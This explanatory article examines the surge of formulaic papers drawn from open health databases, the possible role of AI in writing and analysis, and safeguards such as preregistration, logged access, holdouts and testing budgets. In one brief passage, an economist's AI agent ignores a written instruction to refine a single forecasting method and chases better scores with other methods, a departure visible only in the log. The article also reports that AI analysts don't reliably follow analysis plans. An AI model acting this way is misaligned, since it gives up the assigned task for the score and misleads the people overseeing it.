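As a control, Spick's team counted papers that mentioned genomics, the study of whole sets of genes. Genomics once produced many unreliable findings too, and researchers responded with much stricter significance thresholds, larger combined analyses and registered protocols. The number of genomics papers grew 1.4-fold over the same three years. At that rate, there would have been about 10,700 papers using the nine databases in 2025, close to the forecast, so general growth in publishing can't explain the surge. The comparison can't isolate the effect of AI, though, because much genomics research needs laboratory work that a language model doesn't speed up.

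The titles also became more alike. The word "trends" appeared in 69% of CDC WONDER paper titles in 2025, up from 20% in 2022. "NHANES" appeared in 43% of titles of papers on that survey, up from 22%. The search could find only papers that named their database, so some of the measured growth may come from authors doing so more often, though that could hardly account for a 17-fold rise.

Spick and colleagues think that open access makes databases easy to exploit, and they note that eight of the nine have open elements. Maupin, Spick and Geifman (2025) argue more generally in *Safeguarding Open Science from exploitative practices* that freely available data need safeguards against exploitation. But open download can't be the whole cause, because CHARLS and UK Biobank require an application, MIMIC requires credentials, and TriNetX requires an institutional licence. Spick's team answers that papers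 on UK Biobank typically used its open genetic summaries. That explanation fits FinnGen better than UK Biobank, where words such as "prospective" and "cohort" became more common in titles. Studies of that kind usually follow individual people, whose records are not open.

Open access alone doesn't produce a surge in papers either. Anyone can query much of The Cancer Genome Atlas by computer, yet the number of papers using it fell by a fifth. The nine databases may be more alike in offering authors many variables or conditions that fit the same sentence and the same analysis.

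### The parallel boom in Mendelian randomisation

FinnGen's growth probably reflects another kind of formulaic paper, the Mendelian randomisation study, which uses genetic variants as stand-ins for an exposure. Parents pass on variants more or less at random, so people with a variant that raises vitamin D, for example, should be no richer or poorer on average than people without it. This avoids some of the confounding in ordinary comparisons of people with high and low vitamin D.

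Suppose a genetic variant raises vitamin D by 0.2 standard deviations and lowers the log odds of depression by 0.01. If vitamin D is the only route from the variant to depression, then one standard deviation more vitamin D lowers the log odds by 0.01 / 0.2, or 0.05, which is about 5% lower odds. In the two-sample version, the two numbers come from different studies, and a researcher needs only published summary tables, not individual records.

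The assumption about the route is the weak point. If the same variant also affects body weight, and weight affects depression, the calculation may show an effect of vitamin D that doesn't exist. Researchers need biological knowledge to choose an exposure whose variants meet the assumption, but they can run the calculation without it. A catalogue of 1,000 traits contains 999,000 ordered pairs to try.

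Byrne and Stender (2025), in *More science friction for less science fiction*, report that editors and peer reviewers described an explosion of superficial two-sample papers in 2024. They attribute it to easy analysis software, with language models drafting the manuscripts. They don't give counts. The nearest measure is the growth in papers on FinnGen, whose open summary tables suit the method. Those papers increased 5.5-fold in three years, and the share with "causal" in the title rose from 17% to 31%. False findings of this kind may do more harm than a false association in NHANES, because the method is meant to identify causes.

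### How much of the growth is due to AI?

Most of the evidence that AI caused the surge is its timing, which is less convincing because the surge began before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Suchak's figures imply that the count tripled from 11 papers in 2021 to 33 in 2022, and nearly all of those 33 must have been written before the release. The count then grew 2.5-fold in 2023 and, allowing for that year's missing months, about threefold in 2024. The growth rate barely changed when chatbots arrived, although without them the surge might have slowed.

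The number of papers using NHANES, FinnGen and the Global Burden of Disease rose above trend in 2023. Papers using the FDA's side-effect reports did so in 2024, and those using CDC WONDER and TriNetX did so most sharply in 2025. This staggered timing suggests that a formula for writing papers spread from one database to the next.

AI is now common in medical writing. Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, estimated its use from 1.2 million open-access papers. They tracked 379 words that language models favour and used data from 2018–2022 to project how often those words would have appeared without AI. The word "these", for example, was projected to appear in 33% of abstracts in December 2025 but appeared in 50%. Even if every AI-assisted abstract contained the word, at least a quarter of abstracts must have had AI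 help to produce that gap (0.17 / 0.67). Combining many words gives a much tighter estimate. By this measure, 19% of papers had AI-assisted text in 2023, 52% in 2024 and 89% in December 2025.

These figures are based on wording, and a researcher who asks a chatbot to correct the English in a careful study leaves the same traces as one who asks it to write the whole paper. Estimated use in 2025 was 82% for authors in China and 28% for those in the UK, which suggests that much of it is language help. The figure for methods sections was 54% in December 2025, but a model can polish the description of an analysis that a person ran. The projection also becomes less certain over time, as people pick up or avoid the words that models favour.

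If AI-assisted writing alone caused surges, many more databases should have had one, since the practice had spread across medicine. It may still have helped the recipe spread, because someone with a ready table of odds ratios no longer needed days to turn it into fluent English.

AI help with analysis is harder to measure. Anthropic's survey of social scientists found that 77% of the AI users who had no coding agent still used AI to generate code. Only 6% of respondents in public health regularly used coding agents in early 2026, compared with 39% of economists. Few respondents worked in public health, and Anthropic recruited the sample by offering free accounts, which probably attracted enthusiasts. Few of the 341 NHANES papers can have come from agents, because the count stopped in October 2024, before such tools were widespread. Agent users in the survey had posted about 75% more working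 papers than comparable colleagues but had not submitted more to journals. Early adopters may also have been more productive already.

Ready-made code is a strong alternative to AI as an explanation for the growth in papers. Suchak and colleagues list five free packages that fetch NHANES data, one of them last updated in 2019. TriNetX users can run a matched comparison by pointing and clicking, without code or a language model. Growth in TriNetX papers came mostly from the United States, where the yearly number rose from 205 to 1,309. Spick's team associates these papers with medical schools and conferences.

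Paper mills, which sell manuscripts to people who need publications, are another possible cause. They benefit from using real survey data because checks for fabricated data or images won't flag the papers. An abrupt change in where authors were based may fit this explanation. Two of the 25 NHANES papers from 2014 to 2020 had a lead affiliation in China, compared with 292 of the 316 from 2021 to 2024. For CDC WONDER, the number of papers from Pakistan rose from 1 in 2022 to 553 in 2025. But neither Suchak's team nor Spick's could tell a mill's papers from those of individuals following the same template. Many honest researchers also work under rules that reward the number of papers.

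Such rules produced similar waves before language models. Byrne and Stender recall that Ioannidis and colleagues described a surge of formulaic meta-analyses (studies that pool earlier results) in 2013. Most plausibly, publication pressure and easy-to-use software started the present growth, and AI made it easier to continue. The counts can't show how much AI contributed.

### Has anyone checked whether the findings are true?

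The number of false findings has very probably increased. If each of the 11,577 excess papers reports one main finding, and 14% of those are false, the rate that Jager and Leek estimated for leading medical journals, the surge would add roughly 1,600 false findings a year. The true rate may well be higher, because the 14% covers mostly chance errors in better journals. However, some of the papers make no claim that could be false in this sense. Many papers on CDC WONDER, for example, only describe how a death rate changed. *Journal of Global Health’s Guidelines for Reporting Analyses of Big Data Repositories* asks whether papers that republish extracts from the Global Burden of Disease are original, but such papers may be redundant without being wrong.

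The closest thing to a test of the NHANES findings is *An atlas of exposome–phenome associations in health and disease risk* (Patel, Ioannidis and Manrai, 2026). They paired 619 exposures, such as nutrients, pollutants and signs of smoking, with 305 measurements, such as body mass index and blood fats, and tested 123,774 of the pairs across ten rounds of the survey. They adjusted every test for age, sex, income, education, ethnicity and survey year. About 12% of the pairs tested, or 15,386, passed a 5% false discovery rate. Under a much stricter threshold, the usual 0.05 divided by the number of tests, 5,674 passed.

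About 14,600 of the 15,386 links should be real associations. If none of the other pairs were associated, 5% of them, or about 5,500, would still have p-values below 0.05. Someone who tested every pair once and published every result below 0.05 would have about 20,000 findings, at most about 27% of them due to chance. That share would be higher for authors who used only two rounds of data or tried several specifications, and lower for authors who picked plausible pairs.

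A real association can still be a poor finding. The median link that passed the strict rule explained 0.6% of the variation in the measurement. Adjusting for background factors reversed the direction of 932 of the 5,194 significant links that Patel and colleagues compared. Blood cadmium, for example, was associated with a higher body mass index before adjustment and a lower one after it. The model included standard factors that a careful author would adjust for, but many others are missing from the survey.

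Patel's team also looked for the same links in separate rounds of the survey. Of the 5,674 strongest links, 41% had a p-value below 0.05 in more than one round, compared with 0.8% of the pairs that failed both corrections. The remaining 59% are not necessarily false, because single rounds contain less data and many exposures were not measured in every round. If a link just passed the false discovery threshold in two equal rounds combined, and was equally strong in both, it would be significant in both only about 48% of the time. Among links measured in exactly two rounds, 39% were significant in both.

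The atlas doesn't test the 341 papers, which mostly concern diseases, but it suggests an easy way to test them. A paper that used data from 2007–2018 left out the earlier rounds and the one for 2021–2023. Someone could draw a random sample of such papers and rerun each analysis on the unused rounds. This would expose many chance findings and selectively reported results, though the same confounders would affect every round.

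Papers based on TriNetX are harder to test. Retraction Watch's *The uncomfortable truth an explosion of papers reveals* explains that users see only totals and estimates, not individual records. New records keep changing the data, so even the original authors often can't reproduce their results. Many journals nevertheless require a signed statement that an author had full access to all the data. According to *Is “Full Access to All the Data” Necessary?* (2026), that statement is false in as many as 100 articles in the JAMA family of journals alone. Some of the findings may be correct, but outsiders have no good way to tell which.

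### How journals have responded

Publishers have mostly responded by rejecting more papers. *Epidemiological Alchemy in the AI Era Comes Under Close Scrutiny* (Ide and Nakayama, 2026) reports that PLOS and Frontiers announced they would no longer consider studies based solely on NHANES without additional research. The editor-in-chief of *PLOS One* said the rejection rate for such papers had risen from 40% to 94%.

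PLOS describes its policy more mildly. Its editors apply common standards to the research question and the age of the dataset, and authors must submit a standard reporting checklist. PLOS says the policy targets data dredging and "salami slicing" (splitting closely related results into several papers). The rejection rate suggests that few submissions meet these standards.

Frontiers, which published 22% of the 341 papers, wants new experimental evidence or extra data from the researchers' own institution. In 2025 it rejected more than 12,000 manuscripts as simple queries of public data, including more than 3,000 based on NHANES, according to Kang (2026), *AI生成「無意義研究」湧入醫學期刊 審稿挑戰嚴峻*, a Taiwanese summary of a report by the news site MedPage Today. Across all kinds of paper, about 35% of submissions were removed before peer review and 58% were rejected overall, according to *2025 in review* by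 the company's chief executive, Markram (2025).

The *Journal of Global Health* adopted a checklist for papers based on public databases. In NYU's *Journals and Publishers Crack Down on Research From Open Health Data Sets*, Rumi Chunara, a researcher who sometimes uses such data, called the new policies reasonable and said that checklists take time but "make for good-quality work".

Ide and Nakayama doubt that a 94% rejection rate is desirable. Researchers can reuse a dataset often because it is good, and blanket limits may shut out early exploratory work. Editors also struggle to tell bad faith from inexperience. A rule requiring extra data favours researchers whose hospital has some to add, whether or not their findings are correct. A ban on NHANES-only papers would have blocked the depression results that survived Suchak's correction as well as those that didn't. It would also have blocked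 Patel's atlas, which uses only NHANES.

If editors reject sound and unsound papers at the same rate, they reduce the number of false findings in their journals but leave the share unchanged. To improve the share, they must judge the analysis, which takes the reviewers' time that blanket rules are meant to save. Extra data could help if they came from different patients and the authors had to report the result whatever it was. Adding a laboratory experiment to a confounded survey analysis wouldn't remove the confounding.

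Authors can also submit rejected papers to other journals. The ten journals that published the most NHANES papers accounted for only 43% of them. Spick's counts stop at the end of 2025, too early to show whether the policies reduced the number of papers or moved them to other journals. Byrne and Stender expect authors and mills to turn to new databases once editors tire of one, so they want publishers to warn one another about sudden increases. Ide and Nakayama mention requiring authors to post each manuscript publicly when they submit it, so that their names stay attached to work that journals reject. But OSF Preprints, a general-purpose server, announced in October 2025 that it was suspending operations indefinitely, partly because of AI-generated content and paper mills.

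Spick and colleagues suggest a more radical rule. Journals could decline to publish associations between one predictor and one outcome in an open national survey, treating them as already available because anyone can now compute them. Patel's atlas gives these associations for more than 120,000 pairs. It shows, for example, how the estimate for blood cadmium and body mass index changes with each set of adjustments, which a paper about that single pair would often leave out.

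## Which rules set before the analysis still bind when analyses are nearly free?

A rule still binds when somebody other than the analyst can enforce it. A researcher can promise to follow a plan, but an AI analyst can now run the study in minutes and then write a plan that fits the result. An organisation that controls the data can instead log every analysis, hold back some records, or make each new test harder to pass. These measures slow honest researchers down and reduce their statistical power, and they come too late for a survey such as NHANES, whose files anyone can already download.

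### What preregistration is meant to do

*The Preregistration Revolution* (Nosek, Ebersole and colleagues, 2017) makes the best-known case for posting a dated analysis plan before seeing the results. Researchers use data both to come up with explanations and to test them, and they easily mistake one for the other. Without a plan, readers can't tell whether a significant result came from the only test a researcher ran or from one of 200.

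Even honest researchers can mistake an explanation they formed afterwards for a prediction, because people who have seen a result tend to believe they expected it. Nosek and colleagues imagine a researcher who predicts that a treatment will improve health, measures five outcomes, and decides afterwards that the one that improved was the relevant one. A plan that named the outcome in advance would have prevented this. Researchers may still explore their data freely if they label what they find as exploratory.

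Nosek and colleagues also describe weaknesses of preregistered plans. If a laboratory preregisters every experiment and gets one positive result in 20 attempts, chance is an adequate explanation, and readers need to know about the other 19. A plan can even contain p-hacking, such as a list of exclusion rules to try until one gives significance. Readers can spot this if the plan is public, but in 2017 the website AsPredicted let users keep their completed forms private forever. Under such a policy, someone could have an AI analyst write plans for 100 NHANES hypotheses, run all the analyses, and release only the plans that gave positive results.

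### Two objections from methodologists

Devezer, Navarro and colleagues (2021), in *The case for formal methodology in scientific reform*, reject the statistical part of the argument. They show that researchers may use the same data to choose a hypothesis and to test it, as long as the calculation accounts for the choice. For example, if two groups have equal true averages, a researcher might see which has the higher average in the sample, then test whether that group's true average is higher. With the usual one-sided cut-off of 1.64 standard errors, this test gives a false positive 10% of the time instead of 5%. Raising the cut-off to 1.96 brings the rate back to 5% without a plan set in advance.

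A preregistered analysis can also be invalid. If the plan assumes that measurements follow a bell curve but the real ones include many extreme values, following the plan exactly can give the wrong error rate. Devezer and colleagues warn that registration then adds "a superficial veneer of rigor". In the invented study of a blood marker and depression, a researcher could have registered an analysis that left out income, followed it exactly, and reported the confounded odds ratio of 1.28.

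In *Is Preregistration Worthwhile?*, Szollosi and colleagues object on different grounds. They argue that researchers learn something from a statistical test only if the statistical model matches the theory behind it, and that filing a plan doesn't improve the theory. Their objection applies with some force to formulaic database papers. If a program picks one pair of variables out of 244,650, registering the pair gives no reason to expect a link.

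The critics are right that a valid test doesn't require a plan. But correcting for a choice requires knowing how it depended on the data, which is easy when there are two directions to pick from and very hard when someone picked one of 504 specifications by judgement. AI analysts make one solution affordable. Devezer and colleagues obtained a valid test in their simulation by repeatedly shuffling the data. A user could similarly shuffle the outcome among the participants 100 times, having the agent repeat its whole search each time, to see how often searching alone produces a result as strong as the real one. At $1.68 per search, as in the experiment by Miao and colleagues, this would cost $168. It would work only if the user disclosed the search, and it would not correct for confounding.

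### Do preregistered studies report fewer positive results?

If preregistration reduces p-hacking, preregistered studies should report fewer positive results. Schäfer and Schwarz, Toth and colleagues, and Scheel and colleagues each found this in psychology. But all three comparisons included registered reports, in which a journal reviews the question and method and agrees to publish before anyone knows the result. *Preregistration in practice* (van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues, 2023) excluded registered reports and matched 193 studies that had only a preregistration with 193 similar studies that had none.

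| Comparison | What it counted as registered | Positive results, registered | Positive results, other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheel and colleagues | Registered reports only | 44% | 96% |
| Toth and colleagues | Both kinds | 48% | 66% |
| Schäfer and Schwarz | Both kinds | 64% | 79% |
| van den Akker and colleagues | Preregistration only | 69% | 68% |

The difference is largest where a journal has committed itself in advance and absent where researchers only filed a plan. The two groups in the last row are not quite equivalent, because van den Akker and colleagues counted one result per planned hypothesis for preregistered studies but nearly every test in the results section for the others. The preregistered studies had larger samples, with a median of 216 people against 116, and 55% of them included a calculation of the sample size needed, against 23% of the others. Filing a plan may make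 researchers prepare better, or careful researchers may be the ones who file plans.

That study excluded analyses of existing data, so it is only indirect evidence about databases. *Brain Association Studies in 2024* is more direct evidence because it reviews 515 studies of links between brain measurements and psychological traits, and many of them reanalysed existing datasets. Only 26 mentioned a preregistration, and 21 of those (81%) reported at least one significant link, compared with 475 of the other 489 (97%). The difference is in the expected direction, but 26 studies is a small sample, and the researchers who preregistered had chosen to do so.

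The amount of detail in the plan seems to matter more than filing it. *Do Preregistration and Preanalysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?* (Brodeur, Cook and colleagues, 2024) examined 15,992 test statistics from randomised trials in 15 economics journals. Preregistered trials showed about as much p-hacking as other trials, and many registrations were too vague to restrict the researchers. Trials with a complete analysis plan showed significantly less p-hacking. *Pre-registration and Registered Reports in Ecology and Evolutionary Biology* (Pick, Takola and colleagues) similarly finds mixed evidence for preregistration across disciplines and much clearer evidence for registered reports.

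Researchers also often depart from their plans. *Protecting against researcher bias in secondary data analysis* (Baldwin, Pingault and colleagues, 2022) reports that all 23 preregistered articles in a sample from the journal *Psychological Science* deviated from the plan, and the researchers disclosed this in only one. In 67 clinical trials from leading medical journals, researchers reported an average of 58% of the outcomes they had specified and silently added about five new ones per trial. In another set of 323 trials, researchers registered 45 only after the study ended. The experiments by Wu's and Alizadeh's teams showed that AI analysts don't reliably stick to plans either.

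A good plan also takes effort. In *A survey on how preregistration affects the research workflow*, researchers said preregistration improved their hypotheses and analysis plans but made projects somewhat longer and more stressful. An AI analyst can do much of the writing, which helps honest researchers and, equally, anyone who wants a convincing plan for a result they already have.

### Nobody can see whether the analysis came first

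A clinical trial has no results until it enrolls patients, so a registration dated before the first enrollment proves that the plan came before the results. In a database study the data already exist, so researchers could have run the analysis before registering their plan, and the registration date proves only that the plan came before the paper.

In the worst case that Baldwin and colleagues describe, a researcher runs several analyses, keeps the ones with notable results, and then registers them. An AI analyst makes this nearly effortless. It could run the 504 specifications of the marker study, find the significant result in adults over 60, and draft a plan for exactly that analysis, with a biological reason for looking at old age. The user would register the plan, wait a month, and follow it exactly. The paper would look more trustworthy than one whose researchers had honestly registered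 a plan, found a problem in the data, and reported the change.

Honest users have a milder version of the same problem. Nosek and colleagues describe a political scientist who plans to test whether religious people volunteer more, using a dataset in which she has already seen that political ideology correlates with charitable giving. She hasn't looked at her two variables, but they probably correlate with the two she knows, so she isn't really blind to the answer. Language models learn from published research, including thousands of papers on NHANES, so an AI analyst that proposes a hypothesis about the survey may be repeating a pattern somebody has already found there.

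Baldwin and colleagues suggest that researchers declare their earlier access to the data. Better still, the data's owner could keep an electronic record of who checked out which variables and when. *Preregistration of Analyses of Preexisting Data* offers a ten-question form for studies of existing data. Where researchers have already seen the data, Baldwin and colleagues prefer a multiverse analysis, which reports the results of every defensible specification. This leaves less room for selection, although a biased researcher can still decide what counts as defensible.

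Preregistration for an open survey remains fully checkable if the plan is registered before the data are released. Nosek and colleagues point out that a plan is as good as one for a new experiment if nobody has seen the data, as with government statistics awaiting release. A researcher could find an association in the existing rounds of NHANES and register a test of it on the next round before CDC publishes the files. Anyone could compare the registration and release dates. But the researcher might have to wait up to two years, and the test would use a single round, which has too few people for studying rare diseases.

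### Protocol templates and registers for database studies

Researchers who study drugs in databases have built stricter versions of the preregistration form. In HARPER, a protocol template that two international professional societies published in 2022, researchers state when follow-up starts, every rule for including patients, and the definition and time window of every variable, with the reasons for each choice. The template is meant to let another team repeat the study without guessing, which was possible for very few of the papers that Wang, Sreedhara and colleagues checked.

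A completed HARPER protocol also suits an AI analyst, because it settles many of the choices that agents otherwise make in code the user never reads. In economics, only the pre-analysis plans with this kind of detail reduced p-hacking.

Researchers can post such protocols in a public catalogue of database studies that the European Medicines Agency (EMA), the EU's drug regulator, opened in 2024 to replace an older register. European rules require registration for some safety studies that regulators demand from drug companies, but it is voluntary for most researchers who use databases. The catalogue makes it easier to notice when a registered study's results never appear, but readers can't tell from it whether somebody ran the analysis before posting the protocol.

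*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) proposes a registration form on which researchers report how many prompts and models they tried beforehand. The proposal responds to a simulation of 2,430 versions of one experiment on whether an arbitrary number sways a model's estimates, in which the effect ranged from strongly positive to strongly negative. The paper covers experiments with language models as subjects, so the resemblance to database research is only partial, but both kinds of work offer many defensible choices at almost no cost per attempt. A database form could ask how many specifications the analyst ran, but readers would have to trust the answer unless software that the analyst doesn't control kept the count.

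Vaccaro is also more optimistic about preregistration than the evidence allows, citing van den Akker's study as evidence that preregistered studies report smaller effects and more null results. Neither difference was statistically significant in that study.

### Access that records every analysis

OpenSAFELY, a platform for analysing English general practice records, keeps such a count. *Reducing bias in secondary data analysis via an Explore and Confirm Analysis Workflow* (Thibault, Kovacs and colleagues, 2023) explains that researchers never receive the patients' records. They write their code on simulated records and submit it to the platform, which logs the code publicly and then runs it on the real records inside the data centres that already hold them.

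This addresses hidden searching. A user can still run 504 specifications, but a reader can find out that all 504 were run, including those whose answers the user disliked. If the platform also published whether each result was significant, outsiders could calculate an upper limit on the share of significant results that are due to chance, using the method that Schimmack and Bartoš applied to clinical trials.

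The data holder has to build and pay for this system. This would be easier where users already work on the holder's computers. TriNetX users query pooled hospital records through the company's own interface, and UK Biobank now usually gives access through a cloud platform. Either organisation could probably publish a log without changing much about how people work.

Honest researchers would lose some convenience. Simulated records may not reproduce the relationships between variables, which makes strange patterns and coding errors harder to spot. Researchers with an unusual idea might also dislike showing it to competitors before they publish, though the data holder could delay releasing the log.

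Users can get round a log by searching for a promising result in an open survey or another hospital's records, then running only that analysis on the logged database. This does little harm if the two databases are independent, since the logged analysis then resembles a replication, but it defeats the log if both contain the same patients. A user could also put all 504 models into one script, which would appear in the log as a single entry, so somebody has to read the scripts. AI could help with that if the log holds the code itself and not just the user's description of it.

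UK Biobank uses a lighter form of control. Researchers apply for access, a committee reviews the proposal, and the organisation publishes the approved aims under an application number that every resulting paper must quote. Maupin and colleagues, who regard this as a form of preregistration, audited 321 papers from 2021 to 2025 on topics that often feature in formulaic research. About 7% had no valid application number, and 25% had drifted substantially from the published aims. The share that drifted rose from 12% in 2021 to 28% in 2025.

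These papers were deliberately chosen from a suspicious part of the literature, so the figures don't describe UK Biobank research in general. UK Biobank sometimes approves changes to a project without publishing them, so it may have approved some of the drift. Maupin and colleagues want it to disclose these changes and cancel applications that drift too far.

Even with full enforcement, an application number limits researchers' question but not their choice of analysis. Broadly worded aims, such as finding risk factors for heart disease, would cover hundreds of papers. UK Biobank has an application process, yet it was among the databases whose paper counts surged. Application systems can also be unfair, because fees and committees favour established teams. Maupin and colleagues acknowledge that very restrictive systems can end up in the hands of users with a particular agenda.

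### Data that the analyst can't see yet

Holding back part of the data deals with selection more directly, because a pattern found by searching one group of people has to appear again in another. Thibault and colleagues propose that the data's owner should run the process. A team that wants 15 variables on 10,000 people first gets them for a random 1,000. The team explores these data as much as it likes, then writes an analysis script and posts it on a public register. The owner only then releases the data on all 10,000 people. The team may change the analysis afterwards, but readers can compare the final version with the registered script.

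In the closest test of this idea, 120 teams analysed the same observational dataset. Half wrote an ordinary plan, and the other half developed their code on data in which the researchers had shuffled the key variables. By the teams' own accounts, the second method took about the same effort and led to fewer departures from the plan.

Thibault and colleagues also surveyed people who had applied for data from a long-running British study of parents and children. Of those who answered, 55% thought the study should try the proposed process and 10% disagreed, but 26% said it would make them less willing to use the data. Only 9% of those contacted completed the survey, and supporters may have been more likely to answer.

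In this proposal the final analysis includes the 1,000 people whom the team has already studied. A stricter design splits the data into parts that don't overlap and tests each finding once on the unseen part. In the invented field of 1,000 hypotheses, of which 200 are true, researchers who use all the data at once report 168 true findings and 192 false ones, assuming 80% power and the bias of u = 0.2 that searching can produce. If they search half of the data and test on the other half, power in each half falls to about 51%. The search then yields roughly 122 true and 192 false findings, of which about 62 true and 10 false ones pass the test. The share of findings that are true rises from 47% to 87%, but the researchers lose more than 100 true findings.

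Splitting the data reduces bias from searching but not from confounding, which would affect both halves. The smaller sample matters most for rare outcomes and small groups, where researchers need every record. Teams can also cheat by asking a colleague with full access to run the analysis first, and a team that has received the full data can't be blind to it again.

An agent's search fits this design well, because software can log each attempt and keep the agent away from the held-back data. Shin, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, tried it with an agent that searched for the best way to combine 23 professional forecasts of growth in the euro area. The agent was allowed to edit one script, but not the program that scored each version on data up to 2016. A log recorded every version, including the failures. Three separate searches made 661 attempts in total.

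Shin assembled the data for 2017 to 2025 only after the searches had ended, and used them once. The table shows the forecasting error of each search's best method, where 1 is the error from simply averaging the forecasts.

| | Attempts | Error on the data used for the search | Error on the held-back data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search 1 | 232 | 0.86 | 0.95 |
| Search 2 | 228 | 0.51 | 0.81 |
| Search 3 | 201 | 0.81 | 1.09 |

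All three methods beat the simple average on the data the agent could see. On the new data, the second search's improvement shrank from 49% to 19%, and the third search's method did worse than the average. A researcher who had not tested the methods on new data would have reported three successes. The two methods that still beat the average may have done so by luck, because 36 quarters of data are too few to rule it out.

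Shin had told the agent to improve one method and not to combine it with others, but the searches moved to other methods because these scored better. This was also visible in the log, though the scores would have hidden it. The scoring program enforced its own rules on every attempt, but nothing enforced the written instruction.

Two problems make it hard to apply this experiment's method to a health database. First, the language model may have learned during training what happened to the euro area after 2016, even though the agent's files omit those data. Shin calls the held-back test a guardrail, not proof. Second, a program can measure how close a forecast is to the truth, but not how close a hazard ratio is to a drug's true effect. An agent told to look for the strongest association would be p-hacking under supervision, so a health version would need a different target, such as how well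 the design balances the treated and untreated patients.

An ordinary holdout also works only once. If an agent checks each new idea against the held-back data and keeps whatever passes, it gradually fits its ideas to those data too. *The reusable holdout* (Dwork and colleagues, *Science*, 2015) describes a way around this, in which the analyst never sees the held-back records and can only query them through software.

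If half the records in an insurance database are locked away as a holdout, software can compare the answer from the open half with the answer from the locked half. If the two differ by less than a set tolerance, say one percentage point, it returns the answer from the open half, which the analyst already knew. If they differ by more, it returns the answer from the locked half with a little random error added, and deducts one from a fixed allowance. For example, an agent might find a subgroup in which depression is 2.9 points more common among people with a high level of the marker. If the gap in the locked half is only 0.2 points, the agent might receive an answer of 0.4 and lose one unit of the allowance. When the allowance runs out, the agent can no longer query the holdout.

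The method works because an agreeing answer reveals almost nothing about the locked records, and random error blurs the answers that disagree. An analyst can therefore ask far more questions than an ordinary holdout could answer reliably. Dwork and colleagues demonstrated this with invented data in which nothing could predict the outcome. An analyst who kept consulting an ordinary holdout ended up with a rule that seemed to predict much better than a coin toss, while the reusable version correctly showed that it didn't.

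The tolerance has to be smaller than the effects of interest, and that requires a lot of data. The whole difference in the marker study was two points, so a tolerance of two points could let an entirely false finding through. In half of that study's 20,000 adults, the difference between the top and bottom quarters would vary by about 0.8 points through chance, so a tight tolerance would quickly use up the allowance. The method suits claims files with millions of patients better than it suits NHANES. The data holder also has to run the software and stop people from opening second accounts to get a second allowance.

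### An error budget for a whole database

Logs and holdouts constrain one project at a time, so they don't address the combined testing by the 28 teams that each tested one predictor of depression on the same survey. The data holder could treat all tests on a database as one long series and limit the false discovery rate across the series. But it would have to judge each test as it arrives, without knowing how many will follow.

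Javanmard and Montanari proposed one of the simplest rules for this in 2015. The holder starts with a budget of 0.05 and divides it in advance among all future tests, in shares that shrink. The threshold for each test is:

threshold = share for this test × (discoveries so far + 1)

In this example the shares halve each time, so that they never add up to more than 0.05. Five teams submit one test each.

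| Test | Share of the budget | Discoveries so far | Threshold | p-value | Discovery? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0250 | 0 | 0.0250 | 0.004 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.0125 | 1 | 0.0250 | 0.030 | No |
| 3 | 0.0063 | 1 | 0.0125 | 0.010 | Yes |
| 4 | 0.0031 | 2 | 0.0094 | 0.020 | No |
| 5 | 0.0016 | 2 | 0.0047 | 0.002 | Yes |

All five p-values are below 0.05, but only three count as discoveries. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, applied to all five results together, would have kept every one. The rule used here is stricter because each result is judged before the later ones arrive.

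To see why the guarantee holds, suppose the link in test 5 doesn't exist. The chance that the test passes is its threshold, 0.0016 × 3. If it passes, the list has at least three discoveries, so this error makes up at most a third of the list. On average, it therefore adds at most 0.0016, the test's share of the budget, to the false proportion. The shares of all the tests add up to at most 0.05. This argument works only if earlier results don't change the chance of a false positive in the next test. Tests on the same people can break that condition. A stricter version of the rule allows for any kind of overlap by dividing each threshold by 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 and so on, ending at 1/5 for test 5.

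A budget restores a reason to avoid careless tests, because each one uses up a share that a better test could have had. But when users share a budget, one user's wasted tests leave less for everyone else. Halving the share with each test would exhaust the budget very quickly, so a real system would shrink the shares more slowly. Even if each share were proportional to one over the square of the test's number, the 10,000th test would face a threshold of about 0.0000006 after 2,000 discoveries. A doctor with a good question about a rare disease would have almost no chance of meeting it. Later rules reduce this problem by letting thresholds recover after each discovery.

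Baldwin and colleagues see no need to correct for other people's tests on the same data when the questions are unrelated, and they recommend replication in independent samples instead. A data holder could accept part of this argument and give each approved project its own budget. That would be fairer to researchers who come later, but anyone could get a larger budget by splitting one project into ten.

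Users could also cheat by submitting tests they are sure will succeed, to loosen the threshold for later tests. The fifth test would have faced a threshold of 0.0016 if the first four had all failed, but 0.0078 if they had been sure things, such as the link between body weight and waist size. Such tests also weaken the guarantee for new findings. A list of 100 discoveries with five false ones meets the 5% target, but if 80 of them were obvious, a quarter of the new ones are wrong. The holder would have to refuse tests whose answers everybody knows.

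The testing budget fails if people can run their tests somewhere else first. Anyone with a copy of NHANES can try 1,000 associations at home and submit the best one. CDC can't recall the files, so a budget could work only for databases that never leave their owner's computers.

None of the three systems screens out confounding. In the marker study, the unadjusted odds ratio of 1.28 would appear in a log as a single honest analysis and would appear again in the held-back half. With enough participants, it would pass any threshold in the budget, and the rule would then count it as a discovery and make the next test easier to pass. A data holder could reduce that last effect by calibrating p-values on negative controls before comparing them with the threshold, but only for biases that the controls share.

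## Can AI check findings as fast as it produces them?

AI can't yet check findings as fast as it produces them, though checking has become much cheaper. Nobody can track or limit the analyses run on a survey that anyone can download, but anyone can recheck the papers based on it. AI agents can now rerun a published analysis, rebuild it from its written description, or test whether its result holds under other defensible analysis choices, for $1 to $100. These checks catch coding mistakes and fragile results, but they miss confounding by variables the data don't record, and they still cost more than producing a new analysis.

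### Rerunning the authors' code

The simplest check is to rerun a study's code on its data and see whether the published numbers come out. AI systems were bad at this until recently. *REPRO-Bench* (2025) tested how well AI agents could assess the reproducibility of 112 social science papers, and the best agent was right only 36.6% of the time, even after its developers had tailored it to the task.

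Newer agents do far better. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues, 2026) presents SocSci-Repro-Bench, a benchmark of 221 tasks from 54 papers in political science, sociology, psychology and communication. The team removed names and titles that might let an agent recognise a paper. Claude Code, running Opus 4.6, got 93.4% of the tasks right, and Codex, running GPT-5.3, got 62.1%. Much of the gap arose because Codex couldn't get some of the code to run, for example when a script pointed to a folder on the original author's computer. The team kept only results that came out identically when people ran the code three times, so these figures don't show how much of social science is reproducible.

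The exceptions were ten tasks that nobody could complete because data or code were missing, and the right answer was to say so. Each agent tried each of these tasks three times, for 30 attempts per agent.

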